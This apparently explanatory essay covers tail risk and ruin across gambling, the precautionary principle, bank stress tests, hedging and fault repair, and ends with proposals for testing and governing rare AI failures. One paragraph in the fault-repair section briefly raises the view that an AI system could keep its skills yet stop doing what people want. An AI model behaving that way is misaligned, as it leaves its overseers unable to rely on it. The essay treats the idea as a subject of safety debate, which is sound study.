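A small risk of losing everything becomes a large one if someone takes it often enough. A gambler who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin in each round has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 independent rounds.

The average result can hide this. Suppose the gambler's money grows by 1 per cent in every round that doesn't ruin her. If a large crowd plays 1,000 rounds each, their average fortune at the end is about 7,700 times what they started with, but 63 per cent of them have nothing and the others have about 21,000 times their starting money. After 10,000 rounds, the average is even higher, although only one player in 22,000 has any money left. An investor with a share in every player's winnings could sensibly care about that average, but a single player can't spend what the others won.

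The gambler can fix this by staking only half her money in each round. This lowers the average result after 1,000 rounds to about 89 times the starting sum, but the typical player now ends with about 73 times what she started with, and nobody loses everything.

### The precautionary principle

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply the same reasoning to whole societies. They argue that each risk can look reasonable as a one-off, but the same argument will justify the next, and a society that keeps accepting such risks will eventually meet ruin. Ruin isn't certain, however, if the risks shrink quickly enough. If the first is 1 in 1,000 and each later one is half the one before, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.2 per cent.

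Under their version of the principle, nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe public harm unless it is almost certainly safe, and the people proposing it must prove that it is. Because ruin is permanent, they treat its harm as infinite and reject ordinary cost-benefit analysis in these cases. Any probability of ruin above zero then makes the expected harm infinite.

Taleb and his co-authors apply this rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, which is their answer to the common objection that it would forbid almost everything. They leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because even a severe accident stays fairly local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and which farmers grow over enormous areas. Scale matters because harm usually grows faster than its cause. For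 example, a 10-metre fall causes far more than ten times the injury of a 1-metre fall. For the same reason, they prefer many small, unrelated kinds of pollution to a large amount of one kind.

A second objection is that the principle's reasoning can also count against precautions. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article on regulating AI, argues that the principle gives too little weight to what is lost by going without a technology and overlooks the harm that regulation can do. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that banning modified crops would leave the world unable to stop a plant disease, causing a famine that ends civilisation. The expected harm from the ban is then also infinite, so comparing expected harms can't settle whether to impose it.

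Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by treating some risks as practically zero. They argue that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so familiar practices such as selective breeding have a safety record that new ones lack. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to report a failure. Taleb makes the same complaint about the reassuring histories of surviving businesses.

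Their restriction answers the first objection, since most activities can't ruin the world. But applying it depends on deciding which ones can, and their case about crops is weak on that point, because a gene could spread to every field on Earth without doing much damage.

Kolt prefers a milder rule called *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers maximin a poor guide to most public policy but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities to the dangers. A government using it still has to decide which worst cases are realistic enough to count.

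### Stress tests

Banks and their regulators use *stress tests*. Analysts imagine a crisis, such as a recession in which house prices fall by 30 per cent, and estimate how much a bank would lose. They then check whether the bank would have enough capital left. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected.

Taleb objects that a crisis has no typical size when tails are fat. Suppose a bank prepares for a loss twice as large as the worst on record. Among losses that break that record, one in eight will also exceed the loss the bank prepared for if the tail exponent is 3, and more than one in three will if the exponent is 1.5.

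In a *reverse stress test*, managers start from failure and work out what could cause it. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, including $10 billion in cash, and $5 billion of capital. It fails if its assets lose more than 5 per cent of their value, or if depositors demand more than $10 billion before it can sell anything. Managers then look for events that could cause either outcome, or cause both by forcing the bank to sell bonds at a loss. They can find the breaking point without estimating a probability or guessing the size of the next crisis. But they can list only the causes they think of, and somebody has to decide which of those are worth spending money to guard against.

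Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The US Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario for 2022 was a severe recession with short-term interest rates near zero. The bank did not yet have to take that test, but passing it would have been little reassurance, because the scenario's low rates would have protected the value of its bonds.

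Any of these exercises can also make people overconfident. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his 2011 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Taleb opposed a new government office for measuring financial risk for this reason. He cited an experiment in which German judges gave sentences about 50 per cent longer after rolling a high number on dice. The experiment is evidence that irrelevant numbers can sway experts, but it only indirectly supports the claim that risk estimates lead banks to take more risk. Taleb wanted simple rules and bankers who bear the losses from their own mistakes. A trader can currently collect bonuses for nine good years and keep them after losing far more in the tenth.

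### Spare capacity and hedges

Spare capacity helps against many dangers, including some nobody has listed. Taleb gives the body's second kidney as an example and warns against running a system near its limit. He reports that on one day in August 2007 Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have been too much.

Backups protect a system only from failures that don't disable them all at once. Two generators that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing will both fail one time in 10,000 if their faults are independent. If there is also a 1 in 200 chance of a flood that stops both, the second generator adds much less protection than it seems to. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its emergency generators.

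Investors can instead buy a *hedge*, typically a put option, which gives them the right to sell shares at a fixed price even after a crash. The payoffs can be very large. Universa, a fund that Taleb advises, reported a return of more than 100 per cent during the 2008 crisis and made over $1 billion in one week in August 2015. Such a fund should do well in periods like these, so the gains are little help in judging what it costs investors the rest of the time.

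Hedging against a crash can be expensive. An index from the options exchange Cboe tracks American shares combined with put options that the investor renews every month. It has earned clearly less than the shares alone since 1986, even though the period includes the crash of 1987. If a hedge costs 2 per cent of a portfolio each year, then after 30 years without a crash the investor has about 45 per cent less than she would have had unhedged. Many investors give up before then. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, ended its crash hedges shortly before the market fell in March 2020 and reportedly missed a payoff of more than $1 billion.

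Suppose the same hedge pays 30 per cent of the portfolio's value in a crash. Ignoring compounding, it breaks even if crashes come every 15 years, so investors can't judge whether the price is fair without knowing how often crashes happen, which nobody can estimate well. An investor whom a crash would bankrupt may reasonably pay more than the fair price. Others can own fewer shares instead, and Taleb himself prefers changing the mix of investments to buying insurance.

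### Fixing faults as they appear

Most organisations handle risk by repairing whatever goes wrong. An argument from the debate over AI safety uses a fire insurer to show how this can fail. The figures here are illustrative:

| How often the fire happens | Cost of one fire | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Once in 10 years | $100 million | $10 million |
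| Once in 100 years | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $40 billion | $40 million |

The insurer collects $50 million a year and investigates every fire. Eventually it learns to prevent the two common kinds, which are small and make up 99 per cent of all fires. Its average cost falls from $75 million to $60 million a year, which is still more than it collects, so it is heading for bankruptcy. But it has a 58 per cent chance of going 50 years without a claim. During that time its accounts would look excellent, and its managers would no longer see the small fires that might have kept them worried.

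One weakness in the argument is that real insurers limit their payouts. With a limit of $500 million per fire, the four kinds of fire would cost $20.5 million a year, and preventing the two common kinds would cut that to $5.5 million. Repairing faults works well once something else limits the largest possible loss. A second weakness is that preventing small fires removes useful warnings of large ones only if they share a cause.

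Software is the obvious counterexample, since the largest technology companies release programs full of faults, fix them as users complain and make a great deal of money. They can do this because most faults only annoy people. The approach has a worse record where one fault can be fatal. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly, activating an obsolete function that flooded the stock market with unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes and soon had to merge with a competitor. Testing the new program more thoroughly might not have helped, because staff made the mistake while installing it.

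People who accept all this still disagree about AI. Some think a system that could cause a catastrophe would have to handle unfamiliar situations well, so blunders in rare cases are not the main danger. Others reply that a system could keep its skills in new situations but stop doing what people want. Fixing everyday mistakes would then give little protection, because their cause would be different from a catastrophe's.

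### Proposals for rare AI failures

Kolt uses "algorithmic black swans" to mean large-scale harm to society from unsafe AI. He proposes that regulators should:

- try to anticipate such harm;
- use varied methods that won't all fail together;
- choose rules that still work as AI spreads;
- keep testing new rules;
- give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

He offers these as a roadmap, but most are too general to test. Two officials could both give "extra weight" to the worst outcomes and reach opposite decisions, because he doesn't specify how much to give.

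His illustration of the fourth principle is much more precise. A regulator pays people who find dangerous faults in AI systems and assigns them at random to groups with different rewards. It compares the groups' results with each other and with those of existing reporting schemes. It also secretly plants faults in several systems to see whether anyone catches them. If the searchers find 18 of 20 planted faults and 45 genuine ones, the regulator can estimate that there are about 50 genuine faults, of which about five are still hidden. This estimate assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for a kind of fault that nobody has imagined.

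Developers can also test models on simulated extreme events, including ones that people would struggle with, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The cyclone experiments suggest that a proper test should exclude the whole class of event from the training data. A good score would still apply only to the kinds of event that the designers simulated.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that their systems are safe, assumes that nobody can rule out rare failures across a large population of AI systems. It proposes arranging the systems so that many would have to misbehave at once to cause a disaster. As with the generators, this depends on the systems failing independently. Ten copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same input, so a developer should measure how often the systems fail together as well as how often each fails alone.

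Jin and Lee want AI systems to be *antifragile*, Taleb's word for things that improve when shocks hit them. They recommend exposing systems to rare events in simulations or small trials, inviting outsiders to attack them, and sharing newly found weaknesses in a public register like the one for computer security flaws. They see a developer's reliance on a single passed test as a warning sign. Critics might object that safety calls for caution rather than experiments, but Jin and Lee answer that failures in a controlled trial are recoverable.

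To judge progress, they would track the gap in value between a system's choices and the best possible ones, and count the system as antifragile if the running average of this gap keeps falling. They admit that the gap is hard to measure, since nobody knows the best possible choices in a complicated world. They don't mention that the running average can keep falling after the system stops improving. If the gap is 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year, the average goes from 10 to 7.5 to 6.7 and keeps falling, even though the system improved only once. Reporting each year's gap separately would solve that, but the fire insurer's problem would remain, because a measured gap can shrink every year while the worst failure has yet to appear in any test.

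Dan Hendrycks takes a more modest position in *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a section of his AI Safety Book. Since people can't know when a rare disaster will come or what form it will take, he advises preparing the ability to respond instead of a detailed plan. A developer could test that ability with an unannounced drill, timing how long staff take to notice a fault, withdraw a model and warn its users. The fault would be invented, but much of what the drill measured would also apply to faults nobody had foreseen.
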